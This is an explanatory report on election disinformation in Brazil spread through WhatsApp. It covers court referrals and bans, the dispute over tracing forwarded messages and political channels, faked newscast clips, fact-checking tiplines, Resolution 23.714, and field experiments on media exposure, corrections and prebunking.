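Voters can also complain to the electoral court (TSE), which passes suspicious phone numbers to WhatsApp through a dedicated channel. In the first month of the 2020 municipal campaign, the TSE received 1,037 complaints. Removing duplicates and invalid numbers left 720 accounts, and WhatsApp banned 256 of them (36%). Its automatic systems had already caught about 80% of those 256, according to Congresso em Foco, so the complaints themselves led to roughly 50 bans.

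The court's referrals led to far fewer bans in 2024. The court referred more than 1,000 accounts to WhatsApp over three months. WhatsApp had already banned just over 70, banned just over 20 more in response, and cleared more than 900. Meta explained that most of the reported accounts had sent an unwanted message but showed no sign of automation.

That is plausible, since people tend to report messages they dislike. But a careful operation that spreads its messages over many accounts would also look normal, and WhatsApp judges the complaints by its own terms, using data that outsiders can't check. The figures are good evidence that complaints add very little to automatic detection, but weak evidence that little bulk messaging gets through.

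The market for these services still existed in 2024. Meta acted against more than 40 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for bulk messaging and similar services. It also alerted Google and Microsoft to more than 500 advertisements for such services or for unauthorised versions of WhatsApp.

Judges issued far fewer orders concerning WhatsApp than Meta's other platforms that year. They issued more than 120 orders to restrict WhatsApp accounts and more than 210 for user data, compared with over 3,000 decisions to restrict content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

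### The dispute over tracing forwarded messages

Banning an account doesn't reveal who wrote a message, but the TSE's guide explains how investigators can identify a WhatsApp user. With the full phone number, they can get a court order for the account's IP addresses, which WhatsApp keeps for six months. They then need a second order to make the internet provider name the subscriber. Alternatively, they can ask the phone company who holds the number.

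This identifies the person who sent a message to a known recipient. But if the message has passed through ten phones, investigators have only the last sender's number and would have to work backwards one phone at a time.

In June 2020, Brazil's Senate passed a bill that would have required messaging services to keep forwarding records for three months. The rule would have applied to any message that more than five users sent to groups or lists within 15 days and that reached at least 1,000 people. The records would have shown who forwarded the message, when, and how many people received it, but not its content. Investigators could have used them only in criminal cases and with a court order.

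Supporters argued that the demand was modest because it would have left private conversations alone, applied only to messages that had in effect become broadcasts, and given courts the evidence to punish organisers rather than the relatives who passed their material on. The 2018 lawsuits had lacked that evidence.

Opponents, who included WhatsApp and digital rights groups, made several objections:

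- **Everyone's forwards would need logging.** Nobody knows on the first day which message will reach 1,000 people, so the service would have to record them all and delete most of the records later.
- **The records would be dangerous in themselves.** They would show who communicates with whom, which could expose journalists' sources or activists if hackers or a hostile government obtained them.
- **Matching copies weakens confidentiality.** To recognise two copies of an encrypted message as the same, the system needs some identifier. Anyone with the records and one copy could then find out who else had sent it.
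- **The first sender on WhatsApp may not be the author.** People bring in videos from TikTok or Telegram, and someone who copies a text or re-uploads a file starts a new chain.

The objection about universal logging is hard to answer because the problem is in the bill's design and would remain however carefully a company handled the data. Tracing would also have been less useful against professionals than against an amateur who invents a rumour and forwards it from a personal phone. Tracing a bulk-messaging agency's message would lead to the agency's own SIM cards, which in 2018 were allegedly registered with other people's details. Payments and contracts are a better way to find whoever ordered the messages.

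Later drafts in the lower house dropped the general record-keeping requirement, and the bill stalled there in 2023. Even without tracing, WhatsApp sees messages that users report. A report sends the company a readable copy, which its software uses to decide whether to ban the sender.

### Agreements and data in the 2026 campaign

Meta has signed a cooperation agreement with the electoral court for every election since 2018. The agreements rely heavily on the company's willingness to act. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* reports that in 2022, researchers at the Federal University of Bahia and a national institute for digital democracy concluded that WhatsApp, Facebook and YouTube still had gaps in how they checked content despite signing such agreements.

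The court signed the 2026 agreements with Meta and six other companies on 16 July. *Eleições 2026* (Gusmão, 2026) describes Meta's agreement as the broadest. It connects Meta to the court's disinformation alert system, including for complaints about bulk messaging on WhatsApp. It also lets the court use WhatsApp's business tools to contact voters, which candidates may not do.

An assessment that month of the platforms' written policies rated WhatsApp above Telegram, which had no specific election policy, according to Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says*. But neither app had rules on chatbots, avatars or synthetic content that imitates personal contact between a campaign and a voter. Limits on sending speed would catch a crude version of this. They would work less well against a chatbot that writes a different message to each voter, because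 software can't detect it by looking for identical texts.

Meta published its 2024 totals for accounts banned and complaints handled five weeks after that year's runoff. Comparable figures for 2026 do not appear to be public yet. They may follow, because the TSE order *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) requires platforms' compliance plans to provide for publishing the information needed to monitor their results, except sensitive details.

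Nobody has reliably measured how much of the media Brazilians received on WhatsApp in 2026 was made with AI. Researchers could add AI detection to the methods they used to study public groups in 2018, but detection software makes mistakes on files that have been compressed and re-uploaded.

### The fight over channels

The biggest WhatsApp dispute of 2026 was about channels, where the forwarding caps hardly matter. By 21 October, the pro-Lula channel "Lula's Army" had 7 million followers, and the opposing channel "Tropa do Flávio" ("Flávio's Troop") had 2 million. A channel administrator can reach 7 million followers with one post, while a message sent through private chats with a cap of five would need ten rounds in which every recipient forwarded it to five new people.

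A court can also control channels much more easily, because a judge can read the posts and identify the channel by its web address. Pontes (2026), in *TSE estuda desativar canais políticos no WhatsApp 48h antes da eleição*, reports that the electoral court's president, Nunes Marques, suspended the channel Lula's Army at the request of Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign, which accused it of spreading disinformation. Another judge on the court, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, restored it. He found no grounds for the suspension and ruled that Nunes Marques could not impose it administratively while Cueva was already hearing a case on the channel.

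Nunes Marques suspended the channel again on 13 October for a different reason. Congressman Janones ran it as a supporter, but Nunes Marques considered it connected to Lula's official campaign, so the campaign had to register it with the court. After the campaign did so, Nunes Marques imposed a waiting period before the channel could post or accept followers again, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Decisão de Nunes Marques no TSE volta a tirar 'Exército do Lula'* (2026).

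The court's vice-president, André Mendonça, meanwhile drafted a rule that would have required WhatsApp to switch off all political channels with more than 200,000 followers from 48 hours before the runoff until 24 hours after it. Campaigns already may not run paid promotion online during that period. Mendonça's office said that the draft reflected a consensus within the court and treated all candidates alike. It argued mainly that nobody has time to correct a falsehood in those hours.

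Jornal de Brasília's *Bloquear canais de WhatsApp altera disputa e cria insegurança, afirmam juristas* (2026) reported that lawyers who wrote to the court called it a mistake to treat channels like paid advertising. The comparison is weak because people choose to follow a channel, while advertisers pay to reach people who did not ask to hear from them. The timing was also a problem, because although the rule was formally neutral, four days before the vote it would have cut Lula's side off from an audience more than three times as large as Flávio's.

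Nunes Marques rejected the proposal for 2026. *TSE nega ordem para suspender canais do WhatsApp* (Gemin, 2026) reports that on 23 October, two days before the runoff, the court denied ordering any general block on channels and asked the platforms to treat both campaigns equally. *Ministro do TSE impede suspensão de canal 'Exército do Lula'* (Gullino, 2026) reports that on the same day, at the request of Lula's campaign, one of the court's judges barred any suspension of the Lula's Army channel without a decision by the full court.

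## Faked newscasts and fact-checking tiplines in 2022

During the 2022 presidential campaign, altered clips of *Jornal Nacional*, TV Globo's evening news programme, circulated on WhatsApp and other apps. The presenters seemed to insult Lula or to announce polls showing Bolsonaro ahead. The fake poll clips were probably made with ordinary video editing, although the press and Globo itself called them deepfakes. There is much better evidence that AI was used in an earlier clip, which was not about polls.

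### The altered clips

The earlier clip lasts 14 seconds and was popular by 1 August. William Bonner, one of the two presenters, seems to introduce "the meeting of two bandits" before a shot of Lula hugging his running mate, Geraldo Alckmin. He then seems to apologise for the wrong image and say he meant "a real thief". Pacheco (2023), in *As verdades dos profundamente falsos*, traced the footage of Bonner to the 12 July edition, in which he reported that an electoral court in São Paulo had shelved a corruption case.

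The voice resembles Bonner's, but it is too fast, with a robotic rhythm and no normal pauses for breath. His lips and hands don't match the words. Pacheco concludes that the maker typed a script into voice-cloning software and laid the result over real footage. Comprova, the joint fact-checking project, also attributed the audio to a deepfake tool. It found the clip on TikTok, Kwai (a similar short-video app), Twitter and Facebook, and counted 2.3 million views.

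The best-known fake poll came two weeks later. On 15 August, *Jornal Nacional* reported an Ipec poll that put Lula at 44% and Bolsonaro at 32%. In the altered version, the other presenter, Renata Vasconcellos, gives Bolsonaro 44% and Lula 32%, and the chart shows the same numbers. The clip spread on WhatsApp, Facebook and YouTube. It had 2.5 million views on TikTok, according to Comprova's figures in Pesquisa FAPESP's *Deepfake*.

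Experts disagreed about whether the fake poll video used AI. A columnist for the news site UOL presented it as the first deepfake of the campaign, and Cruz's *A primeira deepfake eleitoral no Brasil* describes a manipulated voice and synchronised lips. Bruno Sartori, who makes deepfakes for television comedy shows, told Pesquisa FAPESP that the makers of the fake polls had used traditional editing, cutting up and reordering the audio. Anderson Rocha, who runs an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas, said AI was possible but the videos would need more detailed analysis. Pacheco found no proof of AI.

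Sartori is probably right. The fake uses the real poll's figures with the two names swapped, so the original broadcast probably contained every phrase the editor needed. Once the chart fills the screen, the editor no longer has to match the audio to the speaker's lips. Cruz noticed that the clip zooms abruptly into the chart, whereas the programme usually cuts smoothly. Such an abrupt zoom is typical of crude editing. His article analyses how the clip looks and sounds but reports no forensic test.

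A later fake poll, in a September clip, showed Bolsonaro with 46% and Lula with 31%, according to the entry for UOL's fact-check in CIMPLE Explorer (2022), a database of fact-checks. The fact-checking agency Aos Fatos debunked another edited *Jornal Nacional* poll on 11 October, during the runoff campaign, according to the same database.

People did make AI videos in 2022, but for other purposes. Sartori published two fictional *Jornal Nacional* interviews, one with Bolsonaro and one with Lula, as satire. In July, after the singer Anitta endorsed Lula, somebody put her face on a pornographic video. Sartori showed it was fake by posting the same scene with other women's faces.

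In September, a video also targeted Bolsonaro, appearing to catch him swearing at his wife, Michelle, before the Independence Day parade. The footage was real, but the original recording had not picked up their conversation. Crusoé's *É falso áudio em que presidente xinga Michelle Bolsonaro* reports that experts consulted by Comprova found only 6% similarity between the voice and Bolsonaro's, and that anything below 80% indicates different speakers. That rules out a genuine recording of Bolsonaro, but either a human impersonator or a poor voice clone could produce such a score.

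These clips were unusual for the campaign. In Briefly's *Brazil's dirty campaign*, AFP's fact-checkers listed the main disinformation techniques of 2022 and described none of them as particularly high-tech.

### Why a newscast is worth faking

Poll reports on *Jornal Nacional* follow the same order: a presenter introduces the poll, a chart appears, and she reads out the figures. Cruz argues that viewers have learned to trust this routine over decades of broadcasts, so a forger who keeps the desk, the colours and the typeface can use the programme's authority to make false numbers credible. In 2022, using a famous journalist was easier than inventing one, which AI could do by 2026.

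Many Bolsonaro supporters saw Globo as an enemy, which made the fakes more useful, because a candidate's lead is more convincing when a hostile outlet reports it. According to CIMPLE Explorer, one false poll circulated with a caption saying that the "no longer so powerful" Globo had given in and shown Bolsonaro ahead.

One version of the August clip has a green and yellow banner across the bottom with Bolsonaro's slogan, "God, fatherland and family", which no real newscast would show. Whoever added it probably expected supporters to enjoy the clip and pass it on, so it isn't clear that the makers were mainly trying to fool undecided voters.

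Fake polls could also make the eventual result harder to accept, because someone who believed that Bolsonaro was 12 points ahead would have trouble explaining a defeat without fraud. In September, Bolsonaro said that if he got less than 60% of the vote, "something abnormal" must have happened at the electoral court, according to Global Voices' *Why fear of a coup attempt is on the horizon* (2022). His communications minister predicted that the public would demand Ipec's closure after the vote. Another rumour was that Ipec shared an address with Lula's institute, and some Bolsonaro supporters went there to check. Lula's coalition brought a video containing that claim to the electoral court, Brasil de Fato reported.

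The real polls overstated Lula's lead. Respected pollsters had him 14 points ahead just before the first round, according to Poynter (2022), and he finished about five points ahead. The fakes were still wrong about who was winning, but people who distrusted the pollsters now had a real error to point to.

### How Globo and the fact-checkers responded

According to CIMPLE Explorer, Aos Fatos published its check of the August clip on 17 August, two days after the broadcast, and UOL's fact-checkers called the clip a montage on 19 August. The clip was easy to check by the standards of video verification, because anyone could compare it with the original programme.

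*Jornal Nacional* corrected the fakes on air on 19 September, more than a month after the first false poll. Bonner told viewers that every Ipec and Datafolha poll since 15 August had shown Lula ahead. Vasconcellos said people were heavily sharing altered clips on WhatsApp and other networks.

The programme was right about the polls but wrongly attributed the fakes to AI. This small error matters in practice because a viewer who looks for a robotic voice or a badly drawn mouth will find nothing wrong with a rearranged recording of Vasconcellos's real voice. Comparing the clip with the original broadcast works for both AI-generated and re-edited fakes.

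Mentions of the programme in Pacheco's collection of tweets containing the word "deepfake" peaked at 92 the day after the correction, compared with about 20 a day when the August clip was spreading. The search missed anyone who shared a fake believing it was real, so we can't tell from these figures whether the correction reached people who had been fooled.

Detection software would not have helped much either. Rocha and colleagues in Hong Kong had built a program that looks for inconsistencies in faces, such as odd texture around the edges. In a test on 112,000 faces, half of them manipulated, it was right 95% of the time on high-resolution video and 88% on low-resolution video. But it would miss reordered audio or a redrawn chart, because it only examines faces.

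The program's alarms are also less reliable when fakes are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 videos sent to a newsroom contain a manipulated face, and that the program is 88% accurate on both real and fake videos. It would catch about 9 of the 10 fakes and wrongly flag about 119 real videos, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct, and a person would still have to check them. By 2026, journalists were sending difficult cases to Rocha's laboratory, including a video of a supposed explosion in the Israeli port of Haifa, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026).

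According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Disinformation a major factor in Brazil election debate*, the newsroom coalition Comprova had grown from 24 members in 2018 to more than 40, including AFP, whose volume of checks rose more than fourfold between January and June 2022. Even so, the Reuters Institute's *Despite efforts to fight falsehoods, Brazil's tight election is threatened* (2022) judged that newsrooms and institutions were addressing only a small part of the problem. Tai Nalon, who runs Aos Fatos, told Poynter that Bolsonaro and his supporters had been attacking the agency since 2018, and that supporters had threatened it with abusive lawsuits.

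### What people sent to the tiplines

The best record of what worried WhatsApp users in 2022 comes from the tiplines that Hale and colleagues studied. Their study combined submissions to three fact-checking organisations with 223,621 queries to the electoral court's WhatsApp chatbot, which gave out voting information and let users check rumours.

| | Fact-checkers' tiplines | Electoral court's chatbot |
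|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 49,422 | 223,621 |
| Videos | 34% | 7% |
| Images | 23% | 6% |
| Links | 23% | not listed separately |
| Text | 17% | 83% |
| Audio | 3% | 3% |
| Average length of a text | 637 characters | 35 characters |

People forwarded suspicious messages to the fact-checkers but used the chatbot more like a search engine. They asked where to vote or typed phrases such as "ballot security", which the chatbot received 7,211 times but had itself offered as an example. The chatbot's checking feature accepted only text until 21 September, so nobody could have sent it the August clip.

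The largest groups of rumours on the fact-checkers' tiplines were overwhelmingly about the vote itself:

- 210 copies of a video falsely warning that a vote would not count if the voter pressed the confirm key too quickly;
- 175 versions of a long text about bribery at the electoral court, without which Bolsonaro would supposedly have won;
- 134 videos about discarded votes in the city of Curitiba, and 131 about a party preparing fraudulent ballots in advance;
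- 122 copies of a video in which the self-described leader of a Luciferian church claimed that Satanist groups had united to help the PT win;
- 114 texts listing towns where Lula had supposedly received more votes than there were inhabitants.

Hale and colleagues do not mention the fake newscasts among their largest groups. But their data start on 1 September, after the August clips had peaked, so the clips may still have been important on WhatsApp. The most popular video made up only 0.4% of submissions, which suggests many small rumours rather than a few dominant ones.

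### Matching claims across platforms

Hale and colleagues also collected 53.8 million tweets and thousands of Kwai videos to see whether the same claims appeared there. Finding matches required software that could recognise reworded and re-edited copies.

For text, a language model converts each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

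cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Within WhatsApp, the researchers grouped two messages together if they scored at least 0.875. A message needed to resemble only one member to join a group, so versions of a chain letter could stay in the same group as the text gradually changed.

For images, they compared visual fingerprints, much as researchers had done in 2018. The video software used only the pictures, not the sound, which was a limitation for fakes like those of *Jornal Nacional*. If someone kept the original pictures and changed only the soundtrack, the software would group the fake with the genuine broadcast.

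Text matching between WhatsApp and Twitter worked badly. The bribery messages averaged 3,945 characters, while tweets were limited to 280, and long messages contained greetings and appeals to share that affected their embeddings. So the researchers took the four largest groups of WhatsApp texts and searched for them on Twitter using a looser threshold, keywords and manual checks. They found 284 tweets about dead people voting for Lula. The rumour reached a tipline at 00:48 UTC on 4 October, 40 minutes before the first matching tweet, so it probably appeared on WhatsApp first.

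The overlap with Kwai was also small. Of 320 groups of ten or more similar videos, 18% contained videos from both platforms, about half contained only WhatsApp videos, and about a third only Kwai videos. The true overlap may be larger, because the researchers could collect only what Kwai's search returned. During October, Kwai stopped returning results for the Portuguese words for "ballot boxes" and "elections". Before that, 15 of the 20 most-viewed results for "ballot boxes" were misleading or meant to cast doubt on the vote.

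Even on WhatsApp, the tiplines and the court's chatbot received different material. Only 18% of the videos, 1% of the images and almost none of the text appeared in both. The chatbot's design explains some of the difference, but the fact-checkers also had largely separate audiences. Among people who submitted more than once, 93% used only one tipline.

The amount of new text rose roughly in a straight line with the number of users. If the tiplines had been receiving nearly everything in circulation, more users would mostly have sent repeats and the line would have flattened. It didn't, so the fact-checkers were missing many rumours.

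### The electoral court's corrections and Resolution 23.714

The electoral court also published its own corrections on a page called "Fato ou Boato" ("Fact or Rumour"), created in 2020. Silva, Bueno and Reis (2026), in *Desinformação eleitoral no Brasil*, counted 38 items from the 2022 campaign and 5 from 2024. Most of the 2022 items concerned alleged fraud with the voting machines. The court is well placed to correct such rumours because it runs the machines, but voters who already distrust the court are unlikely to believe it.

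On 20 October 2022, ten days before the runoff, the court went further and unanimously approved Resolution 23.714. It bans false or seriously decontextualised claims that harm the integrity of the electoral process, including voting and counting. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.714* (2022) gave the court several powers:

- **Fast removal.** A platform that ignores an order to remove a link faces a fine of R$100,000 to R$150,000 an hour, starting two hours after notice. From two days before the vote until three days after it, the platform has only one hour.
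- **Identical copies.** Once the full court has ruled against an item, its president can order the removal of identical content at other addresses, without a new ruling by the full court.
- **Accounts.** The court can temporarily suspend accounts that repeatedly publish false information about the electoral process.
- **Whole platforms.** The president can suspend a platform for up to 24 hours if it repeatedly disobeys, and the period doubles with each further violation.

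The court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, justified the measure with figures from its disinformation office. Complaints that the office sent to platforms had risen by 1,671% compared with the 2020 elections, and about 47% of them came in the 12 days after the first round. Complaints can also rise because more people know how to report something, but the sudden increase after the first round suggests that the problem was getting worse.

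Prosecutor General Augusto Aras challenged the resolution in the Supreme Court the next day. The Procuradoria-Geral da República's *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade* (2022) accepts that fighting disinformation is a worthy aim, but argues that the electoral court had created prohibitions and penalties that only Congress could enact. It also invokes the constitution's ban on prior censorship.

Aras's other main objection was that the resolution let the court act without the usual complaint, which he said undermined judges' impartiality and pushed prosecutors aside. This objection is stronger when the rumour is about the electoral court itself. Aras also objected to giving the court's president powers that belonged to the full court.

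When he proposed the resolution, Moraes argued that if the full court has already found a video unlawful, the same video at a new address needs no new debate, and that making someone start again for every copy would leave the ruling without effect. He also said that deliberate falsehoods interfere with voters' freedom to choose, and that the resolution organised solutions already available in law.

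This is a good answer for copies, as long as they are exact. A news report that debunks a video may contain the same footage, and the president would have to notice the difference within hours. The answer is weaker for suspending accounts and platforms, because those powers also affect posts that no judge has examined.

The Supreme Court refused to suspend the resolution before the runoff. Article 19's Brazilian branch and other organisations backed the court's effort on 22 October, but said society would watch how it used the new powers and point out mistakes or abuses, according to Conectas' *Proteger a democracia brasileira exige combate assertivo à desinformação* (2022).

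In March 2022, Moraes, as a Supreme Court judge, had already ordered the nationwide suspension of Telegram for ignoring court orders, including orders to block accounts. Telegram's founder apologised, the company complied, and Moraes withdrew the order two days later. Telegram then agreed to work with the electoral court against disinformation, something it had previously shown little interest in doing.

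Resolution 23.714 still relied on web addresses, so it could not be applied to copies of a fake newscast in private WhatsApp chats. It could be applied to one on YouTube or in a public Telegram channel if the fake harmed the integrity of the vote.

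## The 2022 experiment that switched off WhatsApp media

Studies of public groups and tiplines can show which rumours circulated on WhatsApp, but not whether they changed anyone's mind. To test this, four researchers at New York University paid Brazilians to stop opening images, videos and audio on the app for three weeks during the 2022 presidential campaign. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reported that these participants recalled fewer false rumours than a control group. However, they were no better at judging whether those rumours were true, and their political attitudes did not measurably change.

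### How the experiment worked

Researchers can measure how a social network affects its users by paying a random group of them to leave it for a few weeks, as earlier teams had done with Facebook in the United States and in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *WhatsApp increases users’ exposure to false rumors*, judged this unfeasible for WhatsApp because leaving would disrupt participants' lives too much. Brazilians use the app to talk to relatives, do business and pay bills, so the few people willing to give it up would probably have been unusual. The researchers instead removed only the media, which earlier studies had identified as the main carrier of misinformation on WhatsApp.

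An early presentation of the study, *The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes* (2023), sets out the steps:

1. From 8 September 2022, the team recruited adults through Facebook advertisements, and 1,947 people responded.
2. The team kept people who were willing to take part, used WhatsApp for more than five minutes a day and used it only on a phone. It invited 1,135 of them, and 773 enrolled.
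3. On 15 September, the treatment group switched off WhatsApp's automatic download of media. They agreed not to open any image, video or audio message for three weeks, but could still read text.
4. The control group did the same for only three days, then went back to normal.
5. Each week, participants sent in a screenshot of WhatsApp's storage information, so that the team could check whether they had been downloading media.
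6. A few days after the vote, participants answered a final survey. 732 people completed it, so only 5.3% of those enrolled had dropped out.

Giving the control group a three-day task was sensible. Without it, the treatment group would have included only people willing to change their settings and send screenshots, who may differ from everyone else.

The treatment began 17 days before the first round on 2 October and ended three days after it, so it covered only the first few days of the runoff campaign. Complaints about disinformation rose sharply after the first round.

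### What changed and what did not

In the final survey, participants saw eight headlines and said whether they had come across each one before and whether they thought it was true. Four were real stories from mainstream media, and four were false rumours that fact-checkers had examined during the month of the experiment. One of the rumours claimed that the electoral court would annul the vote of anyone who voted only for president and left the other races blank.

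| Outcome | How the team measured it | Treatment group compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to false rumours | Number of false headlines recalled | 0.38 standard deviations lower |
| Exposure to true news | Number of true headlines recalled | Lower, but by considerably less |
| Accuracy of beliefs | Headlines correctly judged true or false | No detectable difference |
| Polarisation | Feelings about Lula and Bolsonaro voters, willingness to engage with them, and policy views | No detectable difference |
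| Wellbeing | How happy, anxious and so on they had felt for three weeks | No detectable difference |

A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ from the average. If it was about one headline here, which is plausible for a score from 0 to 4, ten people in the treatment group would together have recalled about four fewer false headlines than ten people in the control group. With 732 people in two equal groups, the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.15 standard deviations, so the true reduction was probably between 0.24 and 0.52 standard deviations. That is a moderate effect and very unlikely to be due to chance.

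Recall is an imperfect measure of exposure, since people forget what they have seen and sometimes "remember" things they haven't. Participants who knew they were supposed to avoid media might also have been more inclined to say a headline was new to them. But this tendency should have reduced recall of true and false headlines about equally, and the drop was much larger for false ones. People also hear true news on television, so the difference fits the researchers' view that false rumours depend more on WhatsApp media.

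The average result for beliefs combines opposite changes in two groups. Participants who had reported receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received it became significantly worse. The benefit for heavy users makes sense, because they had been receiving the most misinformation. The decline among light users is harder to explain, but they may have lost useful news or corrections without being spared many rumours. The team had not registered this comparison in advance, and testing enough subgroups will eventually produce a difference by chance, so both results need repeating.

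### Why beliefs may not follow exposure

A rumour has to do two things to create a false belief. It has to reach someone, and it has to persuade a person who would otherwise have rejected it. The effect of removing media on beliefs is roughly the product of the two:

change in belief = change in exposure × effect of exposure on belief

Suppose that giving up media reduces the share of people who see a rumour by 15 percentage points, and that the rumour persuades one in ten of those who see it. Belief would then fall by only 1.5 points (15 × 0.10). In a study of 732 people, the margin of error on a single true-or-false question is about 7 points. Averaging over four headlines might halve that, but a 1.5-point effect would still be too small to detect.

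The share of people persuaded may well be small. People who dislike Lula are likely to doubt a flattering story about him even if ten relatives forward it. Someone who already thinks the voting machines are rigged may believe a new fraud story the first time they hear it, even in the researchers' own survey. In both cases, belief depends mostly on the person's earlier views and little on how often they saw the rumour.

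### Could the experiment have missed an effect?

Low statistical power is the most serious reason to doubt the null result on beliefs. Ventura (2024), in *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, calls the experiment "low-powered". With 732 participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, but would often have missed smaller ones. If beliefs had improved by a third as much as recall fell, the team would probably not have detected it. The findings rule out a large average effect on beliefs over three weeks, but not a small one.

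The experiment may also have been too short and too late. Three weeks without media cannot undo years of messages about corrupt politicians and rigged machines, and many voters had made up their minds by mid-September. This is a good explanation for the lack of change in polarisation, which builds up slowly. It is a weaker explanation for the results on specific rumours, because fact-checkers were examining those rumours during the same weeks and many participants had probably not heard them before, although old rumours do come back.

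Participants could also still get rumours from text messages, television, other apps and conversation. This limited the fall in exposure but can't fully explain the null result, since recall of false rumours did fall. Ventura and his co-authors also note that the experiment measured only WhatsApp's direct effects on participants, and that larger effects might exist among people who are hard to recruit.

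VoxDev's *Reducing Exposure To Misinformation* (2024), the team's account for a general audience, compares the findings with studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which also found that changing what people saw did not shift important political attitudes. But these studies mostly lasted weeks or a few months, so they could all have missed the same slow effect.

### The 2024 replication

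The team ran a larger version with a stronger treatment around the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil, where the vote was municipal (Ventura and Tucker, 2025, *Deactivation Experiments*). The final sample had 2,220 people, 825 of them Brazilian. For four weeks, some participants gave up WhatsApp media and others limited their use of the app to a few minutes a day. Everyone could earn $15 for surveys and weekly screenshots, and people in the treatment groups earned another $45 if they complied.

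Recall of both misinformation and true news fell again, and participants saw less uncivil political discussion. Their ability to judge headlines did not change, and their political attitudes did not change meaningfully, although early results from India had shown an effect on identity-based prejudice. Unlike in 2022, wellbeing improved. Participants were happier and less anxious, and spent more time on offline activities. The time limit may explain this, since putting the phone away frees up more of the day than skipping videos.

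This makes low power a less convincing explanation for the 2022 result. If the treatment and control groups were about equal in size, the pooled sample was large enough to detect an effect on beliefs of about 0.12 standard deviations. But an effect in only one country could go undetected in the pooled average, and the Brazilian sample was barely larger than the 2022 sample.

Adding reliable news to WhatsApp has not obviously changed beliefs either. In late 2024, researchers asked 601 Brazilians to follow a Globo WhatsApp channel that carried either regional news or fact-checks. Following a channel reduced news fatigue but did not change belief in misinformation or trust in the media.

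### Correcting rumours

Fact-checkers usually work on the second half of the problem, trying to make a rumour less persuasive to people who have already seen it. Batista Pereira, Bueno and colleagues (2022), in *Fake News, Fact Checking, and Partisanship*, tested this in the state of Minas Gerais between 4 and 6 October 2018, just before that year's first round. Interviewers visited 2,236 people and read six false rumours aloud while showing the original images on a tablet:

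- Two flattered the PT, including an invented quotation in which Pope Francis praised Lula's fight against hunger.
- Two attacked the party, including a claim that a British magazine had named Lula the world's most corrupt president.
- Two were about celebrities, including a claim that a Brazilian model had six toes.

The interviewers told a random group of respondents that a fact-checking website had found the rumour false, and told the others nothing. They then asked everyone whether they believed the rumour.

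The corrections made no detectable difference. Depending on the rumour, between 18% and 57% of those who gave an answer believed it. This is surprising because the respondents had just heard that the story was false, and some might have been expected to say they rejected it to please the interviewer. The researchers also pooled earlier experiments, nearly all from the United States and Western Europe. In those, corrections increased the rejection of political rumours by 0.36 on average (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.56).

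PT supporters were more likely to believe the flattering rumours, and the party's opponents were more likely to believe the attacks. But partisan bias can't be the main reason the corrections failed, because they also failed for the celebrity rumours and among the 52% of respondents who neither liked nor disliked any party. Batista Pereira and colleagues point to lower levels of education, newspaper reading and attention to fact-checkers in Brazil than in the countries of the earlier studies. An unnamed website may have had little authority with people who had never used a fact-checker.

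The result applies to a single short correction in one state, and the researchers describe the study as exploratory. A detailed fact-check from a familiar source might work better. A correction from a relative in the same WhatsApp group might too, but the researchers did not test this.

### Warning people in advance

Inoculation, or prebunking, means warning people about false claims before they see them. Researchers working with Folha de S.Paulo and the polling company Quaest tried it around the 2020 mayoral runoff in São Paulo. They surveyed 1,000 people, then offered 575 of them a free three-month subscription to Folha and emailed them a warning about fake news with eight tips for spotting it. The other 425 received nothing. The researchers re-interviewed 731 people in December.

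Only 304 of the 575 opened the email or used the subscription, but belief in four false rumours was still lower in the treatment group as a whole, by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a rumour per person. The effect looks large for such a light intervention, and it calls for caution because the two groups differed from the start, including in how readily they believed rumours, and more people dropped out of the treatment group. Adjusting for the initial differences did not change the result. The email also arrived two days after the runoff, too late to protect anyone before they voted.

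A second trial in early 2022 fixed the problem with the groups. 521 people got only the email and 516 got nothing, and the researchers re-interviewed 694 of them. Belief in seven false rumours fell by less than in 2020, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was clearer for the rumours that appeared in both surveys. Belief in true stories did not fall. This is encouraging because a warning that makes people doubt everything would also make them doubt the real election results.

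A separate study of electoral fraud claims in the United States and Brazil, *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024), compared advance warnings with statements from credible sources vouching for an election's integrity. Both increased confidence in elections. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the findings suggest that warning voters before they hear false claims can help keep them from being deceived.

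The Brazilian results appear to favour warnings over corrections, but they are not a clean test of the two methods because the people, the rumours and the delay all differed. The 2018 respondents answered questions at home about individual rumours, while the São Paulo participants belonged to an online survey panel and had days to absorb general advice. Warnings are still a better fit for WhatsApp, where a fact-checker cannot find everyone who received a particular message.

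### Votes and AI-made media

None of these experiments measured whether misinformation changed an election result. Ventura and colleagues tested hypotheses about exposure, beliefs, polarisation and wellbeing, but not turnout or vote choice. Their sample was also far too small to detect the shift in votes needed to reverse the 2022 runoff. Lula won by 1.8 percentage points, so fewer than one valid vote in a hundred would have had to switch. Detecting a one-point difference in vote share would take nearly 80,000 participants in a simple comparison of two equal groups, though good data on earlier voting intentions would reduce that number.

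The experiment also took media away from individuals while the people around them kept theirs, so it could not measure what happens when activists use WhatsApp to organise a rally or get supporters to the polls. The researchers say they do not rule out such uses. However, false rumours circulated about both candidates, so some of their effects on votes would have cancelled out.

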